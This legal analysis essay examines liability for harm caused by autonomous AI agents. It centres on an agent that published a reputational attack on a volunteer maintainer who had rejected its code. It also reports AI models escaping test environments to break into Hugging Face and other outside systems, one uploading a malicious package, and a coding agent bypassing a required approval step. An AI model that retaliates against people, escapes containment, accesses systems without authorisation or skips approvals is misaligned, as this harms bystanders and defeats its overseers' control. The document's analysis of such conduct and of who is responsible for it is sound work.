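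These sums treat each post as a separate risk, which is too optimistic if all the agents share a model and a personality file. A line in that file such as "Don't stand down" would affect every agent, and a hundred maintainers could receive similar treatment in the same week. But shared faults are also easier to find, because an operator who regularly read the posts of just three or four agents would have a fair chance of noticing one.

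## Could the operator have foreseen the harm, and what caused it?

Comparing the effort of reading posts with the harm they might do assumes that the operator could have expected some harm. MJ Rathbun's operator might deny this, since by their account they asked for bug fixes and nobody told the agent to investigate a volunteer and publish an essay about his insecurity. If the attack surprised everyone, perhaps nobody is to blame for it. To answer this argument in a negligence claim, Shambaugh would have to show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the operator's carelessness caused it.

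### The responsibility gap

Matthias gives the philosophical form of the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

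Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Inspecting it would not have helped, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. Some errors are also unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error.

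The whole argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
3. Supervision often cannot restore control, because the machine is too fast, knows more than its supervisor, or works where no expert is available.
4. Society cannot give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
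5. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm they do, and neither morality nor law has a way to fill the gap.

MJ Rathbun fits the second premise fairly well, although the changes while it ran were probably in its text files, which the operator could read, and not in its models' weights. The third and fourth premises fit badly. Matthias was thinking of systems like a cancer-diagnosis machine in a rural area with no pathologist, or the controller of sixteen lifts. The operator only had to read some blog posts, and nobody needed the experiment.

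### Blame for the earlier choice

The main reply to Matthias is that the blameworthy act came before the essay. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the essay, but a person decided to let the agent publish without review, and had plenty of time to think about it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a responsibility gap. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts in his example without proper warnings. He calls this a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. But the operator had a safer option, which was to hold the posts until someone had read them.

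*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi that shows how the law treats this kind of choice. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers, although the second will owe far more in damages. Similarly, anyone who left a similar agent unattended that week was as careless as the MJ Rathbun operator, even if by luck their agent did no harm.

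Matthias argues that statistical foresight does not help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. But negligence law has never required a defendant to know which journey will end in a crash. On the illustrative figures used for the cost of reading, a single agent has about an even chance of publishing a seriously harmful post within a year. Its operator can decide whether to take that risk without knowing which post will cause the harm.

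This reply makes the operator responsible for taking a risk, which is less serious than writing the attack. It works only if the operator could have recognised the risk when making the choice.

### Risk, type and manner of harm

Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. IMDA distinguishes three levels. Foreseeing the *risk* of harm means expecting that somebody might get hurt, and helps establish a duty of care. Foreseeing the *type* of harm means expecting, say, financial loss or physical injury, and limits the damages a claimant can recover. Foreseeing the *manner* means expecting the particular sequence of events, which the law generally does not require.

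*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is the classic authority on whether the way the harm happened must have been foreseeable. Workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns are an obvious danger of unattended paraffin lamps, so the claim succeeded.

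Without this rule, a defendant could escape almost any claim by describing the accident in enough detail to make it unprecedented. The rule also makes sense because the same precaution tends to prevent both ordinary and freakish accidents. Someone watching the lamps would have prevented the explosion as well as a simple burn. Similarly, an operator who reads the agent's posts can catch a bad one without having predicted how the agent would come to write it.

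Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes a stranger event than the attack on Shambaugh. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a controlled testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction.

| Level | Attack on Shambaugh | Intrusion into Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An agent that argues in public, unread, may hurt somebody | An agent that needs a controlled environment may do damage outside it |
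| Type | Damage to reputation | Unauthorised access to an outsider's computers |
| Manner | Searching a volunteer's past work for evidence of hypocrisy | The particular route out of the test and into Hugging Face |

Shambaugh could probably establish the first two levels. The operator had an agent publishing about its dealings with real people, under instructions to hold strong opinions and not stand down. Damage to someone's reputation is the ordinary risk of that arrangement. In the operator's favour, the personality file was tame and there were few earlier incidents to learn from. Courts are supposed to judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. But the operator only had to foresee that posts it hadn't read might unfairly damage somebody, a risk that existed long before AI agents. Once the angry reactions arrived, the operator no longer had to foresee the harm because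 there was already evidence of it.

The Hugging Face intrusion is more surprising, but much of the surprise is in how it happened. If OpenAI built the environment to keep agents away from outside systems, an intrusion is the kind of harm it was trying to prevent. A hobbyist whose bug-fixing agent did the same thing in February 2026 would have a better defence, because they should have expected bad code, rude comments and possibly deleted files, but perhaps not a break-in. That defence gets weaker as more incidents become public.

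It can be hard to separate the type of harm from the manner in which it happens. Members of the IMDA group discussed a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not foresee theft, but it could foresee financial losses from bad trading, so on one view the type of harm was foreseeable and the theft was only the manner. That conclusion seems hasty, because calling both "financial loss" hides a difference in who is hurt. Bad trades mostly hurt the people whose money the agent is trading, while theft hurts strangers.

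That difference may matter in American courts. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the area of foreseeable danger. Abungu adds that an American claim can also fail if the chain of events was too unexpected. But one court found it foreseeable that a collision would send an engine around a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger.

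### Whether known unpredictability is enough

Some members of the IMDA group suggested that because everyone knows agents do unexpected things, perhaps everyone who develops, deploys or uses one has foreseen this and accepted the risk. The group did not agree on this. Its paper also records the objection that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm.

A user who expects an agent to do "something unexpected" has not foreseen every harm it might do. Otherwise, if an agent that books restaurant tables somehow cut off a hospital's electricity, its user would have foreseen that too, and foreseeability would no longer exclude any harm. Employees, children and dogs also do surprising things, and no court concludes that employers, parents and owners have foreseen all of them. Making people pay for every unexpected harm would be strict liability, which needs its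 own justification.

A narrower version of the claim holds, because an agent acts through tools, and those tools largely determine what damage it can do. An operator who knows that agents are unpredictable and gives one a blog should expect some harmful posts, even without knowing what they will contain. If the agent can also run commands on a company's database, the operator can foresee lost data too, but neither tool gives the operator reason to expect a broken leg.

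One of the IMDA group's real examples fits this version. A coding agent had fixed a bug, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to approve changes, was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. The company may not have expected the workaround, but approval rules exist to prevent unapproved changes.

### What lawyers make of unpredictable machines

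Some scholars think autonomy could make existing liability law unworkable. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) summarises Karnow's argument that negligence and all forms of strict liability depend on foreseeability, and that when complex robots operate in complex surroundings, neither their actions nor the resulting harm is legally foreseeable. Yavar Bathaee, whose work Abungu discusses, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's own builders cannot. This is a good argument about the manner of harm but a weaker one about the type, since nobody needs to understand a neural network to know that it may write something unfair about a person.

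The UKJT takes nearly the opposite view, expecting that developers and deployers will usually be liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that liability is "highly likely", "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely the defendant supervised it or should have done.

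Whether the operator asked for this kind of act depends on how broadly we describe it. The operator had asked for public writing about dealings with maintainers, but can reasonably argue that this did not include researching a volunteer's history in order to discredit him. The first, broader description seems fairer because it matches the permission the operator actually gave.

According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the UKJT also accepts that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. This can be reconciled with *Hughes* because the UKJT's point is about breach, which depends on what a careful programmer would have done. A programmer cannot design a test for a failure that nobody has imagined, but an operator can read a post without having predicted its contents.

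Abungu's article concerns American personal injury claims against AI developers. He builds on Gabriel Weil, who would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, and on Maarten Herbosch, who thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. Abungu adds a reason why unpredictability should count against developers. Following Andrew Selbst and colleagues, he traces unpredictability to "abstraction choices", in which developers give up the ability to interpret and control a system in exchange for better performance. He argues that it would be unfair to let them escape liability by citing unpredictability they engineered.

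Abungu would make the main change at the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury considers whether the defendant was careless. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage. Most states still do, and many of them examine the claimant's particular injury in detail. He wants judges to ask only about broad categories, such as whether autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would then examine the facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, the American term for the limit on liability for remote consequences. Almost any injury by an agent would fit one of those broad categories, so it would mostly be up to juries to limit liability.

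The argument from abstraction choices is stronger for autonomy than for opacity. If every sufficiently capable model is opaque, a developer can avoid opacity only by not building one, which is close to Matthias's point about lifts. Autonomy is easier to adjust, and it is the part of the argument that applies to the MJ Rathbun operator, who did not design any model but chose to tell the agent "you respond, dont ask me".

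### Causation and the but-for test

Even if the harm was foreseeable, the operator is liable only if their carelessness caused it. Under the usual "but for" test, a court identifies what the defendant did wrong, imagines the same events with that one thing put right, and asks whether the harm would probably still have happened. The result depends on which act of carelessness Shambaugh relies on.

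His best argument is that nobody reviewed the post before publication. A careful person who read it would have held it back, so the attack would not have appeared. The operator could hardly reply that they would have approved it anyway, since that would have been careless too.

It is much harder to show that the lack of an instruction to ask before acting externally caused the harm, because the agent might have ignored such an instruction, as it ignored the one rule in its file.

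Sometimes an expert can fill a gap like this by experiment, as Mandagere reports the UKJT suggesting. Suppose an expert sets up the same agent, has a maintainer reject its code 100 times, and gets 20 attacks. With the instruction to ask first restored, there are only 8. If the instruction never provokes an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the share of attacks it prevents is

1 − 8/20 = 60%

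A civil claimant must show that something is more likely than not, so 60 per cent would be enough. If there were 12 attacks with the instruction in place, the share would be 40 per cent and the claim would fail. These figures are invented, and the real experiment would be difficult because nobody outside knows which model wrote the post.

### Whether the agent's decision breaks the chain

A defendant can satisfy the but-for test and still escape liability if someone else's independent act came between the carelessness and the harm. Lawyers say that such an intervening act breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer, who knows that some people misuse knives but is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's decision breaks the chain. A developer or deployer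 of AI is similarly unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent the misuse when they could and should have.

If an agent's decision to publish an attack broke the chain of causation, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. The decision looks something like a human one, so it might seem to have the same effect as the decision of the criminal with the knife, but the criminal is a person whom the victim can sue.

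The UKJT compares an autonomous AI with a child. As Mandagere explains, a child's act does not usually break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. The comparison helps Shambaugh only in part, because adults are responsible for their own poor supervision, not for everything a child does. The operator's responsibility would therefore still depend on whether the operator was careless.

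Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar result without relying on legal doctrine. He assigns responsibility to whoever accepts an output and acts on it, so responsibility passes from the model to the agent software and finally to the agent's owner. This describes the system clearly, but as a legal rule it is too generous to suppliers, because a company that carelessly supplies a dangerous product can be liable even though the customer chose to use it.

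Ars Technica's invented quotations are a better example of an intervening act. The site would have had no story without the attack, but its staff made their own decisions about using an AI tool and checking its output, without any influence from the operator. A court would probably treat the quotations as the publication's own wrong.

### When several parties were careless

The but-for test can give an absurd answer when several breaches combine. Suppose a model provider carelessly omits a safeguard, a framework provider carelessly leaves out an approval step, and an operator carelessly ignores the agent's posts. Suppose also that harm follows whenever any two of these protections are missing. Since all three are missing, the harm would still have happened if only one of the parties had been careful. On a strict but-for test, all three therefore escape responsibility.

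English law has a way around this, called material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no individual contribution was necessary or sufficient. The claimant then only has to show that a party's breach materially contributed to the harm. Courts already use it in industrial disease and medical negligence cases, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why they could not use it for AI.

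The principle still holds a party liable only if that party committed a breach. No public evidence shows that OpenClaw or any of the model providers was careless in the matplotlib case, or which provider's model wrote the post.

Another exception covers gaps in scientific knowledge. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims by workers with an asbestos cancer who could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. They only had to show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. The UKJT suggests that courts might take a different approach to causation where an AI's opacity makes it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. But English judges have kept *Fairchild* narrow, and the identity of the model that attacked Shambaugh is a different kind of problem, because a log would have recorded it.

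### What logs and written reasoning can prove

A full log of an agent's activity records the instructions it received, the model that produced each output, the tools it used and the time of each step. For MJ Rathbun, a log could show whether the operator sent a message between the rejection and the attack. That would help a lot in deciding whether the agent acted alone or the operator directed it, which are Shambaugh's two main scenarios.

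Missing records can count against the person who failed to keep them. Under *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), if a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, an English court judges the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The UKJT gives the example of a developer who should have recorded an AI's inputs and did not. Whether a hobbyist has a duty to keep logs is less clear. Deleting the agent's machine after the attack became news, as the MJ Rathbun operator reportedly did, would look worse than never having kept logs.

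Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which developers call a chain of thought, and this text can look like an admission of wrongdoing. In the IMDA group's imaginary case of an assistant that hacks a cloud provider, the assistant mentions the user's instruction to ask first in its written reasoning, then sets it aside. If that reasoning reflects how the assistant really decided, the user could argue that a better-worded instruction would not have prevented the harm, so any fault in her wording did not cause it.

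A model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other text, so the reasoning is not a direct record of the calculations inside the model and may leave out what determined the action. IMDA cites both Barez and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought is Not Explainability* (2025) and an article by the research group METR whose title says such reasoning may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful".

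If an agent's written reasoning mentions an instruction, that still proves the instruction had reached the model. The reasoning is also part of the model's input for its next step, so it may well influence the action. An expert could test this by changing the reasoning and running the model again. If the agent does the same thing whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning was probably not the cause.

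MJ Rathbun's published log, *Two Hours of War*, is weaker evidence than reasoning recorded at the time, because it was written after the event for an audience. Public records confirm several of the steps it lists, but its heading "Counterattack" does not establish that the model was retaliating when it began its research.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. It added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, which bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI did so autonomously. "Used" should cover an operator, and "developed" should cover a model provider.

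Legislators were acting pre-emptively, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence. It did describe an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

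The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. In September 2025 the Senate added a subsection to preserve other defences, so a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people or companies. Claimants must prove everything they had to prove before, so the statute does not create strict liability.

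If California law applied, the MJ Rathbun operator could no longer use "the agent did it by itself" as a defence. The operator could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected such an attack, that reviewing the posts would not have prevented it, or that a model provider was partly to blame.

These arguments overlap with the forbidden one. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the aim of AB 316 as stopping defendants from treating an AI's autonomous conduct as an "independent cause". But a defendant can still argue that the same conduct was unforeseeable, and the statute expressly allows evidence of that. Courts will have to decide how much of the forbidden argument defendants can reuse as a claim about foreseeability. AB 316 should at least prevent a defendant from winning on autonomy alone, without explaining why they could not have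 expected or prevented the harm.

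## Wrongs that depend on intent, knowledge or authorisation

In a negligence claim, an operator who never read the agent's posts has to explain why not. Other wrongs depend on what the defendant meant, knew or permitted. A person commits deceit only if they make a statement knowing it is untrue or not caring whether it is true, and the main American hacking offences require that a person meant to access the computer. For these wrongs, an operator who gave no orders and read nothing may be better off than one who paid attention.

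*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which nobody has the required state of mind. A user asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI launches several more agents to gather material, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted work. Nobody can sue the agents. The user made a lawful and very general request, and the developer supplied a tool with many lawful uses. If a person had done the copying, a court could have held that person responsible.

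### Ways of attributing an agent's act to a person

Responsibility is easiest to attribute when someone ordered the harm. If the MJ Rathbun operator told the agent to attack Shambaugh, the operator is as responsible as if they had written the post themselves. Criminal law has long treated people who use a child or a deceived adult to commit a crime this way. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares this with ordering a dog to attack someone. The dog cannot form a criminal intent, so the law looks to the intent of the person who gave the order. Because the doctrine requires that person to have had criminal intent, it does not cover an owner whose dog attacks unprompted.

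Accomplice liability is no easier to establish. According to an article in Just Security, aiding a crime requires conscious participation and conspiracy requires an agreement to commit an unlawful act, so carelessness is not enough for either.

Authorisation is broader than instruction because a person can permit a kind of act in advance without choosing the specific act. Roman law distinguished the two when slaves, who had no legal personality, did business for their masters. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it, while a master who had just given the slave a fund to manage was liable only up to the value of the fund.

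Despite the name, an AI agent is not an agent under agency law. American law defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control, and owes them loyalty. Software cannot agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty.

For a similar reason, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI. According to the UKJT, vicarious liability requires a second legal person who is liable for the wrong, which an AI cannot be, although an employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses an AI carelessly at work.

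*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI would have been liable automatically if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. But when an OpenAI agent does the same thing, the victim has to find a person who was at fault. A company that replaces staff with agents could therefore escape a liability it used to have, even though it still chooses who or what does the work and still profits from it.

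The UKJT accepts one exception, for non-delegable duties like those hospitals owe their patients. Mishcon de Reya adds the example of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, and reports that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in using the AI. These duties are rare. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The school had taken charge of her, and she had no say in how it arranged her lessons. Shambaugh was never in the operator's care, so the exception does not help him.

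When the law cannot attribute a machine's act to the organisation behind it, the person closest to the machine may take the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Mukherjee and Chang report that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for systems they had little control over. The MJ Rathbun operator does not fit this description well, because the operator chose the agent's task, permissions and level of supervision.

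### Whether the operator published the attack

Defamation is the obvious claim for Shambaugh. In England, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), a claimant must show that the statement referred to them, reached a third party, and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The agent named Shambaugh on a public website, so only serious harm is in doubt. Some readers took the agent's side, but he is not known to have lost any work. In a blog passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he describes a later danger, that a future employer might ask ChatGPT to review his application, and it might find the post and report that he is a "prejudiced hypocrite". In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court required claimants to prove the actual or likely effect of the words, so he would need evidence that such harm was likely.

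English law does not require an intention to defame, but the defendant must have published the statement, and a person who set up an agent can dispute that. The UKJT's draft distinguished primary publishers, who create a statement, from secondary publishers, who pass on other people's. That distinction works badly when software wrote the words. After consultation, the UKJT's final statement instead says that a person is a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks this is more likely if the person manually reviews the output before publication or deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives "robo-journalism" as the straightforward case.

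The operator did not review the post. They set the agent up to publish to the public, but apparently as a hobby, so they meet only part of the UKJT's description of a commercial publisher. Their responsibility therefore depends largely on what counts as authorisation.

A newspaper owner who lets a columnist publish without review has surely authorised the column, including the parts the owner would have cut. The operator had told the agent to "blog frequently" about its work and its dealings on GitHub. The attack was a blog post about that work and a dispute there, so it was the kind of writing the operator had requested.

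In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), however, an English judge held that a publisher must be knowingly involved in publishing the relevant words, and declined to treat internet service providers as publishers of messages their customers had posted. The operator did not know what the agent had written about Shambaugh either. But the providers were carrying messages that other people had decided to write, while the operator had commissioned a blog that no other person was writing. The instruction to "blog frequently" therefore looks like authorisation, though a judge who followed *Bunt* closely could disagree.

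"Respond how you want" gives the agent more freedom over content. An operator who has said that will find it hard to argue that the agent exceeded its permission by responding angrily. But the operator quoted the phrase as a typical message and has not said that they sent it after Shambaugh's refusal, so it might have concerned a harmless question about code. The personality file can support either side. Its statement that "everything else" is "fair game" sounds like very broad permission, but it comes after an instruction not to be an asshole. The operator could argue that the attack broke the one limit they had set.

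Shambaugh's argument is much stronger for the period after the operator heard about the complaints. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), somebody put up a verse on a golf club's wall, and the people who ran the club left it there. The Court of Appeal held that they could be responsible for publishing it because they could easily have taken it down, although they won the case on other grounds. The operator could likewise have deleted the post in minutes. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the UKJT would go further, and that even a company that only licensed its model to others might be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. If so, it is hard to see how an operator with full control of the blog could avoid being one.

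A court would probably not dismiss Shambaugh's claim early, because responsibility for publication depends so heavily on the facts that judges seldom rule it out without a trial. LexisNexis' *Defamation* (2024) describes *Mir v Hussain*, decided that year, in which the High Court allowed a claimant to argue that the defendant took part in the publication or, alternatively, that someone published as the defendant's agent.

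### The advantage of not looking

If reading the output makes a person more likely to count as its publisher under the UKJT's test, a cautious operator takes on a legal risk that a careless one may avoid. An operator might reasonably conclude that it is safer never to open the agent's blog.

Authorisation does not require review, so an operator who stops reading but has told the agent to publish can still be a publisher. Burges Salmon adds that several common defences will not be available for statements that an AI wrote alone and nobody reviewed. The wording of the Defamation Act 2013 suggests why. The defence of honest opinion fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion, and the public interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest. It is difficult to hold either the opinion or the belief without having read the statement.

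An operator who chooses not to monitor an agent is less likely to count as a publisher but has a weaker defence if a court decides they are one. American law has similarly mixed effects.

| Legal question | Operator reads every post | Operator reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher in England? | Very likely | Depends on whether general permission is enough |
| English defences | Available if the operator held the necessary opinion or belief | Several probably unavailable |
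| Careless under American law? | Reading is evidence of care, but approving an obvious falsehood is not | Failure to read is evidence of carelessness |
| Knowing or reckless falsehood under American law? | Possible if the operator doubted the post | Hard to prove |

In England, a hobbyist who wants to avoid liability may still be safer not reading what the agent writes, because someone who is not a publisher doesn't need a defence. Courts could remove most of the incentive not to read by treating general permission to publish as authorisation. They would then have to accept that a person can be liable for words they never imagined, as newspaper owners already can be.

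Deceit requires more human involvement. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that English law requires a person to know that a statement is false, or be reckless about its truth, and to intend others to act on it. The UKJT thinks the person need not have read the particular statement, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting the AI's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it. Someone who designs an agent to mislead investors could therefore be liable for false statements they never read. The MJ Rathbun operator's instructions contained no request for false statements.

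### Fault and immunity in American law

The United States gives speakers more protection than England does. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may set a lower standard for private individuals as long as they require some fault, and most have chosen negligence.

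Shambaugh would probably count as a private individual. He maintains well-known software, but few people outside programming had heard of him before the attack. He has since written and spoken about it widely, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure by defaming them.

He would therefore have to show that the operator was careless about the truth of the post. An operator who lets a language model write about real people and checks nothing would find this hard to deny. *Gertz* also allows compensation for damage to reputation, humiliation and mental anguish, so it matters less that he lost no money. But on subjects of public concern, a claimant who proves only negligence cannot recover punitive damages, or damages that a court presumes without evidence of injury. Those require actual malice, which is hard to establish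 against someone who never read the post. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court said that a reckless defendant must have had serious doubts about the truth, and an operator cannot doubt claims they haven't read. The court later added, in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice. The operator's instruction "You respond, dont ask me" shows that they avoided work, but not that they suspected the posts were false and preferred not to find out.

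The post also has to contain a false statement of fact. Calling a maintainer insecure or hypocritical is mostly opinion, which American law protects unless it implies false facts. Shambaugh says the agent's posts included obvious factual hallucinations, and his claim would have to focus on those that damaged his reputation.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), one of the first American rulings on defamation by AI, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon worked out that this was false and never published it. The court relied on ChatGPT's warnings about errors, found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and noted that Walters had suffered no damage. Shambaugh's case is stronger on most of these points, because the agent published its claims publicly and some readers believed them.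 However, the blog identified its author as an AI agent, and a defendant could argue that readers should have been sceptical.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the providers and users of online services from being treated as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. GitHub is therefore likely to be protected in the United States, even if it leaves a defamatory post online after a complaint. The Act defines a content provider as a "person or entity" responsible, at least in part, for creating or developing the information. MJ Rathbun is neither a person nor, on the usual view, an entity, so the operator cannot easily claim that the agent was the other provider. The operator might instead name the company that trained the model, but that argument is weak because the operator's own instructions and personality file helped to produce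 the post. It would also expose the company to liability, because the company could no longer say that it merely carried somebody else's words.

English law protects websites less than American law does. One defence, in section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, assumes that a person posted the statement and that the website can contact them after a complaint. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the UKJT finds it unclear whether anyone counts as the "poster" of an AI-generated statement. A website that hosts an agent's blog could therefore face a claim that an American website would not.

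### The break-ins of July 2026

The same problem of missing intent arises when an agent enters someone else's computer. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the company had reduced the models' safeguards against hacking and placed them in a closed test environment with a single restricted link to the outside. On 9 July the models found a weakness in that link and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and counted about 17,000 actions in under two days. It did not know who was responsible until OpenAI identified its own models several days later.

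Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face break-in the first cyber attack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) questions the idea of rogue machines and argues that the models were doing what people had asked, which was to achieve a goal by any means necessary. Both descriptions can be true, because people had asked the models to break into things but had not asked them to break into Hugging Face.

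OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which programmers download code for their own work. This is the most worrying incident for shared projects, because a harmful package can reach people who have no connection with the test.

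Techdirt thinks the Claude models reasonably concluded that everything around them was simulated, since their instructions said so. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A human tester who made the same mistake might have a defence to a charge of intentional hacking, but would find a negligence claim harder to answer.

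### Why hacking law fits these cases badly

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Its principal offences all require a particular state of mind.

| Offence | What a prosecutor must prove | Difficulty when an agent broke in |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | No person decided to access it |
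| Fraud | The defendant knowingly accessed it and intended to defraud | No person was trying to defraud anyone |
| Damage by transmitting code | The defendant knowingly caused the transmission and intended the damage | No person intended the damage |
| Reckless damage | The defendant intentionally accessed it and recklessly caused damage | Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access |

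Cohen and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on this risk, think the offence of reckless damage could apply. A prosecutor might argue that it was reckless to run a highly capable model with its safeguards off, give it hacking tasks and leave it some connection to the outside. This fairly describes recklessness, but the offence also requires intentional access, and their argument does little to show that the access was intentional.

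Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. The appeal court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do so much damage. But Morris designed the program to enter other people's computers, so he intended the access even if he misjudged its effects, whereas OpenAI intended its models to stay in the test. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that a carmaker's remote software update had damaged a vehicle, but Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars.

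A different case reached the federal appeal court for the Ninth Circuit in the summer of 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser agent that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon had told the company to keep the agent off its site. As Wu recounts, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that order around the start of August. According to Techdirt, the appeal court said that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. When a shopper sends an agent to Amazon, it is fairly easy to identify a person who chose the website, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face. If only people can access a computer, and no person meant to access Hugging Face's, then nobody may have committed the offence.

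Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only if they prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. The statute also excludes civil claims for negligently designed software. A company in Hugging Face's position might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, subject to the usual limits on recovering purely financial loss.

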